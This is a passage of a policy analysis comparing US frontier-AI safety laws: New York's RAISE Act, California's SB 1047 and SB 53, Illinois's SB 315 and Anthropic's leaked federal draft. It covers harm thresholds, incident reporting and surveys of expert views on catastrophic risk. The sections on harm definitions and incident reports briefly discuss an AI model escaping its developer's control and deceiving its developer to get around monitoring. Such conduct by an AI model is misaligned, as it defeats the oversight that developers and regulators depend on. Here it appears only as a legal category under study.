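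In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection was a reason for clearer wording, but it does not explain why the wording had to be California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, suggest that the governor's side saw SB 53's approach as less likely to provoke the industry. They add that many people regarded the rewrite as a concession to technology companies.

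The table compares the bill the legislature passed with the law as amended. Its sources are the bill's text, Davis Wright Tremaine, MultiState, and the clause-by-clause *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* by Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Origin of the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | SB 53 |
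| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered as such | SB 53 |
| Size of harm | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | SB 53 |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment | SB 53 |
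| Incidents to report | Events such as theft of a model or failed controls, if they show increased risk | Mostly events that kill or injure someone | SB 53 |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | RAISE Act; the 24-hour rule is from SB 53 |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | SB 53 for the first violation; the second figure is new |
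| University research | Exempt | Exempt | RAISE Act |
| Connection with New York | Model developed, deployed or operating there | The same | RAISE Act |
| Oversight | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Attorney General and a new office that can write rules | New |
| Registration and fees for large developers | None | Both | New |

The copying was extensive. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that most of the legislative findings (the opening statements about why a law is needed) were the same in both states. Gluck found that the definitions of catastrophic risk were identical. In the rules on safety frameworks, the main difference was that California asks developers to describe how they "approach" a list of tasks, while New York asks how they "handle" them.

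Most of the borrowed language was weaker than what it replaced. Transformer noted that the June bill might have covered a developer with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, because of its spending on computing. The final law's main duties, however, depend on revenue. The Californian text is stricter in two ways, though. Its threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100, and Gluck points out that it leaves out the June bill's demanding test for linking a developer to harm caused by someone else.

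In their statement on the signing, published by the New York State Senate, Bores and Gounardes listed the 72-hour deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations and the new office among the law's advantages over California's. The bill they had passed included neither the office nor the fees that pay for it. The negotiation added some oversight, but it also removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the fines by nine-tenths.

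Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026. The original bill would have taken effect 90 days after she signed it in December. Under the amended law, the duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's alert, both give the 2027 date.

Hochul's rewrite complicates the charge against the advocacy groups. Encode and the Secure AI Project formally sponsored SB 53 but had no documented part in drafting Bores's bill. When Hochul replaced his language with California's, a change observers saw as a favour to industry, she brought text the groups had sponsored into New York law. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that SB 53 covers models companies use only internally mainly because Encode negotiated hard to keep that provision. New York's final law contains the same rule, which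 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. If Revanur is right, Encode's negotiating over SB 53 also shaped New York's law, through a governor who was trying to soften the bill.

The new office gives outside groups another way to influence the rules, because it can add reporting requirements by regulation, which Californian officials cannot do under SB 53. Revanur said Encode was already working on implementation in both states, including whether the offices enforcing the laws had expert staff. Ball had worried in 2024 that people who helped write SB 1047 might end up interpreting it. It is reasonable to want a new regulator to have expert staff, but it would be fair to ask the office to disclose which groups and companies advise it on rules and appointments.

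### Illinois and the return of audits

By 2026, legislators in other states had a text they could copy with little political risk. Earlier in his career, Bores had himself copied a California law that stops employers from claiming inventions their workers make in their own time. The technology industry supported him because an identical rule created no extra work.

Illinois Senator Mary Edly-Allen's frontier AI bill, SB 315, closely followed the Californian and New York laws. It was announced on 13 May 2026 as part of a package of eight bills, and the state Senate passed it eight days later by 52 votes to 5. The bill cleared the legislature by a large majority before the end of the month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Edly-Allen later signed a letter with Wiener, Bores and Gounardes. The California State Senate's press release announcing the letter describes the New York law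 as building on SB 53 and the Illinois law as the first to require outside safety auditors.

Illinois offers better evidence about who influenced the text than New York does. CNHI, which carried a report by the nonprofit Capitol News Illinois, says that the Senate's amendments followed recommendations and requests from four sources: the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments did the following:

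- set out who may carry out an audit, what it must cover and how to protect a company's confidential information
- delayed a deadline from 2027 to 2028
- added requirements to the safety framework
- made large developers file disclosure statements and pay fees, as in New York
- clarified that the bill created no civil liability

The report doesn't list who requested each amendment, but one fairly clearly answered a complaint from John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader. He objected in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, and a week later the bill was amended to specify who could be one.

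The Secure AI Project helped draft SB 315, in that it asked for changes to the bill's wording and legislators acted on its requests. But a company that the law would regulate, a state agency and members of the opposition party did the same. If requesting amendments counts as authorship, the bill had at least four outside authors with different interests.

The audits provoked the most resistance. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, the industry group that had fought the RAISE Act, called them an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The bill's main duties applied only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, although Kudon argued that this would soon be a small sum in AI. TechNet, a trade association, raised the stronger objection that auditors would have to judge safety subjectively, without national standards or certification. Legislators gave developers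 until 2028 to comply. This leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise that the audits need, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. This was a change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and, as Revanur's interviewer at 80,000 Hours pointed out, had opposed audits during the debate over SB 53. OpenAI now called its approach "reverse federalism", in which several large states pass nearly identical laws and companies follow the same rules everywhere because that is cheaper than treating each state separately. The matching laws then act as a national standard even though Congress, which normally sets national rules and may override the states, has passed nothing.

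A company has an interest in this arrangement because it gets one set of rules instead of fifty, and the existing rules mostly require documents that leading developers already produce. OpenAI might also have come to accept more regulation. Revanur offered several possible reasons: its employees had noticed its lobbying and objected, outside groups had pressured it, and its earlier strategy of fighting nearly every bill was failing. These are guesses by someone who negotiates with the company, and she was careful not to credit Encode alone.

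It is harder to judge whether a shared template helps or hinders stricter laws. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that modest requirements might lead to stronger ones or might become the long-term norm. Kudon complained that audits broke an understanding that three states would follow the same framework, which is some evidence that modest requirements could become the norm. But Illinois added the audits that both earlier states had dropped, and OpenAI still backed the bill, which supports the view that modest requirements can lead to stronger ones.

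### Anthropic's draft for Congress

Matching state laws also weakened one argument for federal preemption. Preemption's advocates had predicted conflicting rules for frontier models, but Phillips-Robins and Singer observed that these had largely failed to appear. Members of Congress still wanted a national law. On 23 July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The lawmakers had circulated a discussion draft in June. The bill would set duties according to a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

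Anthropic wrote its own bill and shared it confidentially with lawmakers. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October. Much of it resembled California's SB 53. The bill defined a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the damage thresholds mirrored California's. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

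AI-safety advocates attacked Anthropic's bill as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, set out their main complaints. Both bills required outside evaluators, but Anthropic's let the evaluators certify themselves and never allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

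Under the draft, the department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Encode's Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law.

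The two bills differed less on preemption than the argument suggested. For the most part, both would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 while leaving child-safety laws alone. Anthropic's bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Together with the ban on federal standards, this meant only Congress could have tightened the rules later.

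The draft would have placed requirements on Anthropic and its rivals, and Hashim, a severe critic, acknowledged that it improved on the FRONTIER Act's rules for company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. He also thought that Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had targeted it capriciously. Such a company might reasonably want a judge to decide whether officials could shut down its product, and other developers might want the same protection. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

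Fear that officials would act arbitrarily explains the role of the courts well. It explains the self-certified evaluators less well, because a bill could have licensed evaluators through an independent body, or at least set qualifications for them, without giving officials the power to stop a model. This looks more like regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve it. It also fits the changes to SB 1047 that Anthropic sought in 2024, which limited officials' powers. Anthropic may sincerely distrust regulators with broad powers, but it would also benefit from weaker ones, and the text of a bill cannot show which motive mattered more.

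Comparing Washington with the states suggests that who can see the text matters about as much as who drafts it first. In California, advocacy groups helped write the opening version of SB 1047, and companies and legislators spent months cutting it back in public. In Illinois, Anthropic made its requests to a legislature that was also hearing from a safety group, a state agency and Republicans, and the audits stayed in the bill. In Washington, Anthropic wrote the whole opening text and chose who saw it. It promised changes within four days of Politico publishing the draft.

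## Whether the bills' wording depends on a forecast of catastrophe

None of the three bills mentions human extinction or human-level AI, and none predicts when a catastrophe might happen. Opponents who thought the bills embodied the sponsoring groups' beliefs therefore had to infer those beliefs from the harms the bills are meant to prevent or from duties that would be pointless unless the beliefs were true.

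### The harm definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, aimed to prevent critical harm. It counts a harm if a covered model causes or "materially" enables it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) instead uses the term catastrophic risk, meaning a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a disaster of a certain size. In New York, the June 2025 text that the New York State Senate printed kept the term critical harm. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopted SB 53's definition.

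| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion, ignoring falls in share value |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
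| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creating or using one, with mass casualties | Creating or using one | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime by a model acting alone | Any, by a model acting alone |
| Other crimes by a model | With limited human oversight | With no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
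| Escape from control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Other harms of similar severity | Included | Not included | Not included |

The definitions now require fewer casualties. SB 53 itself required more than 100 in July 2025, according to the California Assembly, and more than 50 by September. In most other ways the definitions have become harder to meet. The dollar threshold doubled, SB 1047's open-ended last category disappeared, and SB 53 requires all the damage to come from one incident.

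The bills' definitions of harm have also come to allow less human involvement. SB 1047 covered a hacker who attacked a water system by following a model's precise instructions. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". New York made a similar change. The bill its legislature received in March 2025 covered crimes by a model acting with "limited human intervention", and by June the phrase was "no meaningful human intervention".

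An attack in which a gang used a model as an expert adviser to black out a state would have counted as critical harm under SB 1047, but would probably fall outside SB 53's definition. Under the later definitions, weapons are the main case in which harm counts even if a person is fully in charge. These definitions give more weight to models acting alone, which critics had called science fiction, and less to criminals using a capable model.

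### Five cases

The following cases are invented. Each assumes that the model and its developer are large enough for the law to apply.

| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack on a power grid costs $600 million | Critical harm, if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions | Not critical harm; the cost is too low | Below the threshold |
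| Many small frauds total $1.2 billion | Critical harm, if the model acted with limited oversight | Probably critical harm, if the model acted alone | Probably outside, because there is no single incident |
| A model evades its developer's control and injures nobody | Not critical harm, but possibly a reportable incident | The same | Outside unless it creates a risk of disaster; reportable only in some cases |
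| Hiring software is biased | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| A chatbot is linked to one suicide | Outside | Outside | Outside, but arguably reportable |

The result for the power grid assumes few people were hurt. A long winter blackout could kill more than 50, which would bring it within SB 53 if the model had acted alone. SB 53's definition also covers foreseeable risk. A developer whose model had done $600 million of damage to one grid could hardly call a billion-dollar attack unforeseeable, so the capability would belong in its safety framework even though the damage fell short of $1 billion.

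SB 53's drafters evidently considered fraud, because the bill's list of crimes includes theft by false pretence. But a thousand separate frauds are not obviously one incident, even if they are coordinated, and a court would have to decide. If human criminals chose the victims and used the model only to write the messages, the frauds would probably fall outside all the definitions.

Oddly, SB 53 names a model's escape as a cause of catastrophe but does not require developers to report every escape. A loss of control is reportable if it kills or injures someone. A harmless escape is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the model escaped harmlessly through a software flaw, without deceiving its developer, the developer probably would not have to report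 it. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act did not name escape as a cause of disaster, but they required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour, or the escape of its weights, demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

Biased hiring software falls outside every definition, however many applicants it rejects, because discrimination is not among the crimes or weapons they list. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, an alert from an employment law firm, notes that most state AI laws focus on bias, discrimination and similar matters. The frontier bills are unusual in leaving them out.

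SB 53 could arguably cover the suicide, even though one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. Its category of incidents in which a "loss of control" causes death has no minimum number of victims, and the law does not define "loss of control". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as models operating harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". On that description, the Attorney General could argue that a chatbot that urged a user towards suicide was out of control, but the more natural reading is that the legislature meant a model that its developer could no longer restrain.

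None of these definitions requires anything close to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and governments regulate dams and chemical plants to prevent accidents of that size. The text supports Wiener's statement to Lofgren that the harms need not be existential.

### The removal test

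Another way to test whether the bills' wording depends on the groups' beliefs is to imagine a legislator who does not share them. This legislator gives no weight to human extinction and thinks that human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, is many decades off. The legislator still accepts that criminals misuse software, that complicated systems fail, and that a model might help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon.

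Without a forecast of catastrophe, SB 1047's shutdown duty would lose part of its rationale. The bill required a developer to be able to promptly stop a model's training, the finished model, and any copies or modified versions under the developer's control. Being able to stop a finished model is sensible for any product that hackers might take over. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, a concern that arises from a model being widely used, not from it acting on its own. The requirement to be able to stop training is harder to justify, because a half-trained model that nobody outside the company can use threatens the public only if it can act on its own or somebody steals it, and switching off the original does nothing about a stolen copy.

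The safety framework requirements would remain almost unchanged without a forecast of catastrophe. A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen without believing that the model will soon be smarter than its makers. SB 53's ten required topics include industry standards, the security of model weights and the company's internal management, all of which would suit many dangerous industries. Gluck notes that neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires any specific test, so a company that doubts the more exotic risks can cover them only briefly in its framework.

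A few details of the frameworks do depend on a stronger view. SB 1047 required developers to explain how their tests addressed the possibility that a model could help create another covered model in a dangerous way, and the June RAISE Act had a similar requirement. AI that builds better AI is central to forecasts of a sudden leap in capability. The requirement would also help somewhat against ordinary criminals, who might use one model to train another without safeguards. SB 53 has no such requirement.

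The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which was in SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act, would also make sense without a forecast of catastrophe. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, Gounardes compared his bill to the safeguards people expect of "any company working on a potentially dangerous product". The comparison fits the release ban well because unreasonable risk is a familiar standard in negligence law.

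Most of the rules on incident reports would also make sense without a forecast of catastrophe. A legislator who doubts the forecast could still want to know about a stolen model or an injury. The category for models that deceive their developers is less familiar, but a system that defeats its own monitoring is defective however intelligent it is. A sceptical legislator might keep the category and expect few reports.

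The rules on internal use would be the hardest to justify without a forecast of catastrophe. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified SB 53's regular summaries to the state by saying that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment", and quoted the governor's working group on systems that might learn to deceive people and get around oversight. If a legislator sets that possibility aside, the remaining risks are mostly theft, misuse by employees and occasional expensive malfunctions. Those are real problems, but weak grounds for requiring a special report every three months.

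The idea of regulating internal use predates SB 53. SB 1047 required a risk assessment before a developer used a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The June RAISE Act defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use, so its ban also applied to internal use. Gluck, comparing that version with SB 53, writes that the RAISE Act had no specific requirements for internal use, which is true only in the sense that it had no separate section on the subject.

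Without a forecast of catastrophe, there would still be a reason to protect whistleblowers, but no reason to limit protection to the reports that SB 53 covers. Employees of any secretive company may know about dangers that the public does not, and the sponsoring groups' argument that few laws cover AI development does not depend on how bad the dangers are. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk and of violations of the act itself. A legislator who doubted the forecast would want engineers to be able to report lesser dangers too. SB 1047 was broader in one respect, since it let employees report any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including models too small for the rest of the bill to cover. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations criticised SB 53 from the opposite direction, objecting to a "one-off standard for a single sector".

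The removal test therefore leaves most of each bill intact, but only because it removes so little. A legislator who also doubted that a model could help anyone build a weapon or carry out a huge cyberattack would have almost no reason to vote for the safety frameworks, the incident reports or the ban on release. Support for the bills depends on a belief that disaster is possible enough to justify precautions, but it doesn't require a belief that disaster is likely, let alone a forecast of extinction.

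### Promises that companies had already made

The sponsoring groups and their allies argued more simply that the bills mostly held companies to their own promises. Calvin had described SB 1047 this way. By 2025 the argument had become part of the law. One of SB 53's findings describes published safety frameworks as a practice that the major developers had "already voluntarily established", and adds that not all of them reported consistently enough. The final RAISE Act repeats the point. Anthropic also made it in its letter supporting SB 53, which said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches.

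*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares six state bills with a European code of practice, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024, and a proposal that Anthropic published for legislators. All nine documents call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. These four duties make up most of SB 53 and the final RAISE Act.

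SB 1047 went beyond companies' promises with its outside audits, checks on data-centre customers and penalties. CSIS found that the bill's shutdown duty went well beyond anything considered in the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. Whistleblower protection also goes beyond the Seoul commitments, which do not include it.

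The ban on dangerous releases falls in between. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act would have let a court decide whether the risk was unreasonable. The difference is large because a company can relax its own threshold when a competitor gets ahead. Even SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

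The voluntary commitments are good evidence that SB 53 required little of the leading companies, but they do little to show that its text is free of the disputed view, because the companies' frameworks are themselves plans for preventing catastrophes. A law that copies those plans also adopts the reason for them. Supporters can fairly say that this reason came from the industry as well as from activists, but a critic who thinks the companies were wrong, or were advertising how powerful their products were, will not think copying their plans improved the law.

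### Regulating models or uses

Critics replied that the decision to regulate models at all reflects a forecast of catastrophe. AI laws in other states mostly deal with what a system does to people. Kohler mentions Utah's rule that generative AI must disclose that it is artificial, and Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 instead imposed duties on how companies trained and tested a model before anyone had used it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations predicted that regulating development instead of harmful uses would hold back innovation.

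In his veto message, Newsom made the related complaint that the bill ignored whether a system operated in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Developers would have had the same duties whether a model summarised emails or helped run a hospital. This makes sense only if the danger lies in what the model could do rather than in what it is used for.

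Kohler treated the possibility of catastrophe and the choice between regulating models and regulating misuse as two of the separate questions that divided supporters from opponents. The critics' inference is weaker because the second question does not depend entirely on the first, as there are other reasons to regulate a developer. It may be the only party able to prevent a harm cheaply, since a bank cannot remove a model's knowledge of how to break into banks. Punishment after the event also does little good when the culprit is abroad or cannot pay. Legislators apply such reasoning to medicines and cars, whose makers have to test them before sale even though patients and drivers can misuse them.

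CSIS reports that the European Union also regulates general-purpose models, but includes large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm among the risks. Large-scale biased hiring would be much easier to fit into that scheme than into SB 53. A legislature can regulate models without limiting itself to catastrophes, so the American bills' narrow list of harms is better evidence of the sponsoring groups' priorities than the bills' focus on models is.

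The critics' point is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copied it. Bengio, defending SB 1047, said that such models carried risks of irreversible harm that a line in the terms of service could not fix. But irreversibility is a reason to act before release only if the harm might be very large, since a state could reasonably wait and see with smaller harms.

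California later gave a more modest justification. The governor's working group advised legislators to ask about "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied this idea to SB 53 and said that each cause on the bill's list had previously required an expert. They argued that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could explain how to make a new one. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 also exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere. Marginal risk depends on a model's capabilities, which researchers can test without predicting when AI will match human intelligence.

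The bills' scope still rests on the assumption that dangerous abilities come with general ones, because they apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever those models are for. By September 2025 even the Chamber of Commerce and its allies were not disputing this the way opponents had in 2024. They told the committee that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and referred to the "very real risks" of small but malicious models. This may have been a tactic, since a bill that covered small developers would have been harder to pass, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the dangers are imaginary.

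### How much of the view is in each bill

Of the bills, SB 1047's wording depended most on a forecast of catastrophe. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the spring 2024 version's test for hazardous capabilities included a margin for error and for later modifications. The final text dropped that test but still imposed duties before training began and required companies to be able to interrupt it. These provisions fit a belief that a model might become dangerous before release. Yet two of the bill's four categories of harm, weapons and attacks on infrastructure, were mainly about people misusing a tool, and its findings refer to "novel threats to public safety and security" such as weapons of mass destruction. Critics can fairly say that the bill reflected a strong expectation of dangerous capabilities, but they are wrong to say that it wrote fear of extinction into law.

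The June 2025 RAISE Act had fewer provisions that reflect a forecast of catastrophe. It imposed no shutdown duty, and it required a safety plan before deployment rather than before training. It did require developers to test whether a model could escape their control, and its ban covered internal use. Bores's remark about reducing the chance that AI "kills us all" shows that he had extinction in mind, but his definition of critical harm starts at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

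SB 53 is harder to classify because its language is closer to the sponsoring groups' view than SB 1047's was, but its duties are further from it. The findings cite concern about "malicious uses and malfunctions", including loss of control, and the definition, unlike SB 1047's, lists a model's escape as a cause of catastrophe. But a company that takes none of these risks seriously can comply by writing a framework, following it and publishing summaries.

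Legislators had an analysis of SB 53 from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that went well beyond the bill. It said that the finish line in the race to human-level AI "may not be far away", described a possible "technological singularity", in which AI designs its own successors, and cited a statement about the risk of extinction. It quoted Hendrycks, whose organisation was no longer involved in the bill, on what persuasive AI might do to public debate. It also noted considerable disagreement among experts about deceptive or rogue AI and called such risks "more speculative" than harms that had already occurred. Some legislators may have voted for SB 53 because of the forecasts, but the forecasts were not written into the law.

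By 2026 the wording had largely settled. The final RAISE Act copied SB 53's definition, so what holds for SB 53 also holds for it. CSIS found that all the American bills it compared cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by models with little human control, and that most add loss of control. New York's legislators did shorten one of the findings they borrowed from California, keeping the concern about "catastrophic risks" but leaving out the reference to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

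## How widely the view of catastrophic risk is held

Opponents who called the belief behind the bills fringe rarely said how uncommon a belief must be to count as fringe. Ball came closest when he wrote of a "handful of academics". A workable test would call a view fringe if fewer than about one in ten of the people best placed to judge it agree with it, or if nearly everyone who holds it belongs to one small movement.

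The answer also depends on which of three beliefs a critic has in mind:

- AI could cause mass casualties, or help someone cause them.
- AI could cause human extinction.
- One of these disasters is likely soon.

A biologist who worries that a terrorist might use a model to design a pathogen can hold the first belief and reject the other two. The case for the bills depends on little more than the first belief, so a finding that few experts feared extinction would weaken it only slightly.

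### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% took part, according to its *FAQ*. One question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates.

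That version of the question went to 1,321 people, so at least 660 researchers gave extinction or a similar outcome a chance of 5% or more. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or higher. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

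The researchers answered the survey in October 2023, so it is a poor guide to opinion now. But it is well suited to testing what critics said in 2024, because it took place four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

A larger survey seems to point the other way. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published papers on AI, and they used 4,260 of the replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, counting only the replies used. The team distrusts questions about probability because such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how unsure they are, so it asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4%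 mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%.

Karanam, a member of the team, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that AI researchers mostly are not. The survey question can't support that conclusion, because it allowed each researcher only one main worry and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so nearly every worry got a small share. Misinformation got 8.8%, job losses 7.1% and bias 4.5%. If a worry named by fewer than one in ten researchers counted as fringe, all three would be fringe concerns, which is implausible. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could sensibly be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening.

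The answers show that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first, and that many worry about people misusing AI, a concern close to the one behind SB 1047's lists of weapons and cyberattacks. But Karanam notes that few respondents described a particular misuse, so some may have meant deepfakes.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which keeps a standing panel of people from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The panel had 339 experts when it started in November 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 62%. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record,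 put it at 70%.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers; 15% of those invited | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%; one wording gave 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 4,260 researchers; 4% of those invited | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
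| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Chosen panel; 339 experts at its launch | Probability that AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |

The institute's threshold of 50 deaths nearly matches SB 53's, but the two count different events. Forecasters most often expected the disaster to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon was a less likely source, about level with transport accidents. SB 53 does not list ordinary errors or road accidents among its causes, and it excludes lawful federal activity. Part of the 62% therefore covers disasters the law does not address. The law also covers some disasters the institute does not count, because its damage threshold is one-hundredth of the institute's.

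The same experts thought a global catastrophe much less likely. The institute asked about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, under different assumptions about how fast AI improves. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid enough that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

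Most of the panel therefore accepts the first belief. Extinction would have to be less likely than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but few would call a risk of several per cent this century negligible. Belief that a global catastrophe is likely within a few years seems rare, although one cannot tell from a median exactly how many people hold it. Critics of the fear of imminent extinction were probably right that it was a minority view, even among people who work on AI risk.

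### Selection and wording

People who worry about AI may be more willing than others to answer surveys about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large that effect can be. Before an event at Harvard, the organisers asked an audience that had chosen to attend almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. Some of the gap may come from two more years of AI progress and a small change in the wording, but much of it is probably due to who chose to attend.

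In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in its survey. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined because too many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would exaggerate concern about catastrophic risk.

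AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to take its survey. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and it paid people to respond. About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, but 95% of those who answered at least one finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had no strong reason to seek out the survey, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

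That result makes it hard to attribute the 5% to committed activists, but a person who has barely considered a question may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows". AI Impacts acknowledges the concern that people unused to probabilities might say 5% when they mean something far smaller. It calls the numbers rough guesses but says they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. This rebuts the claim that the view was fringe, though it can't show that the view was right.

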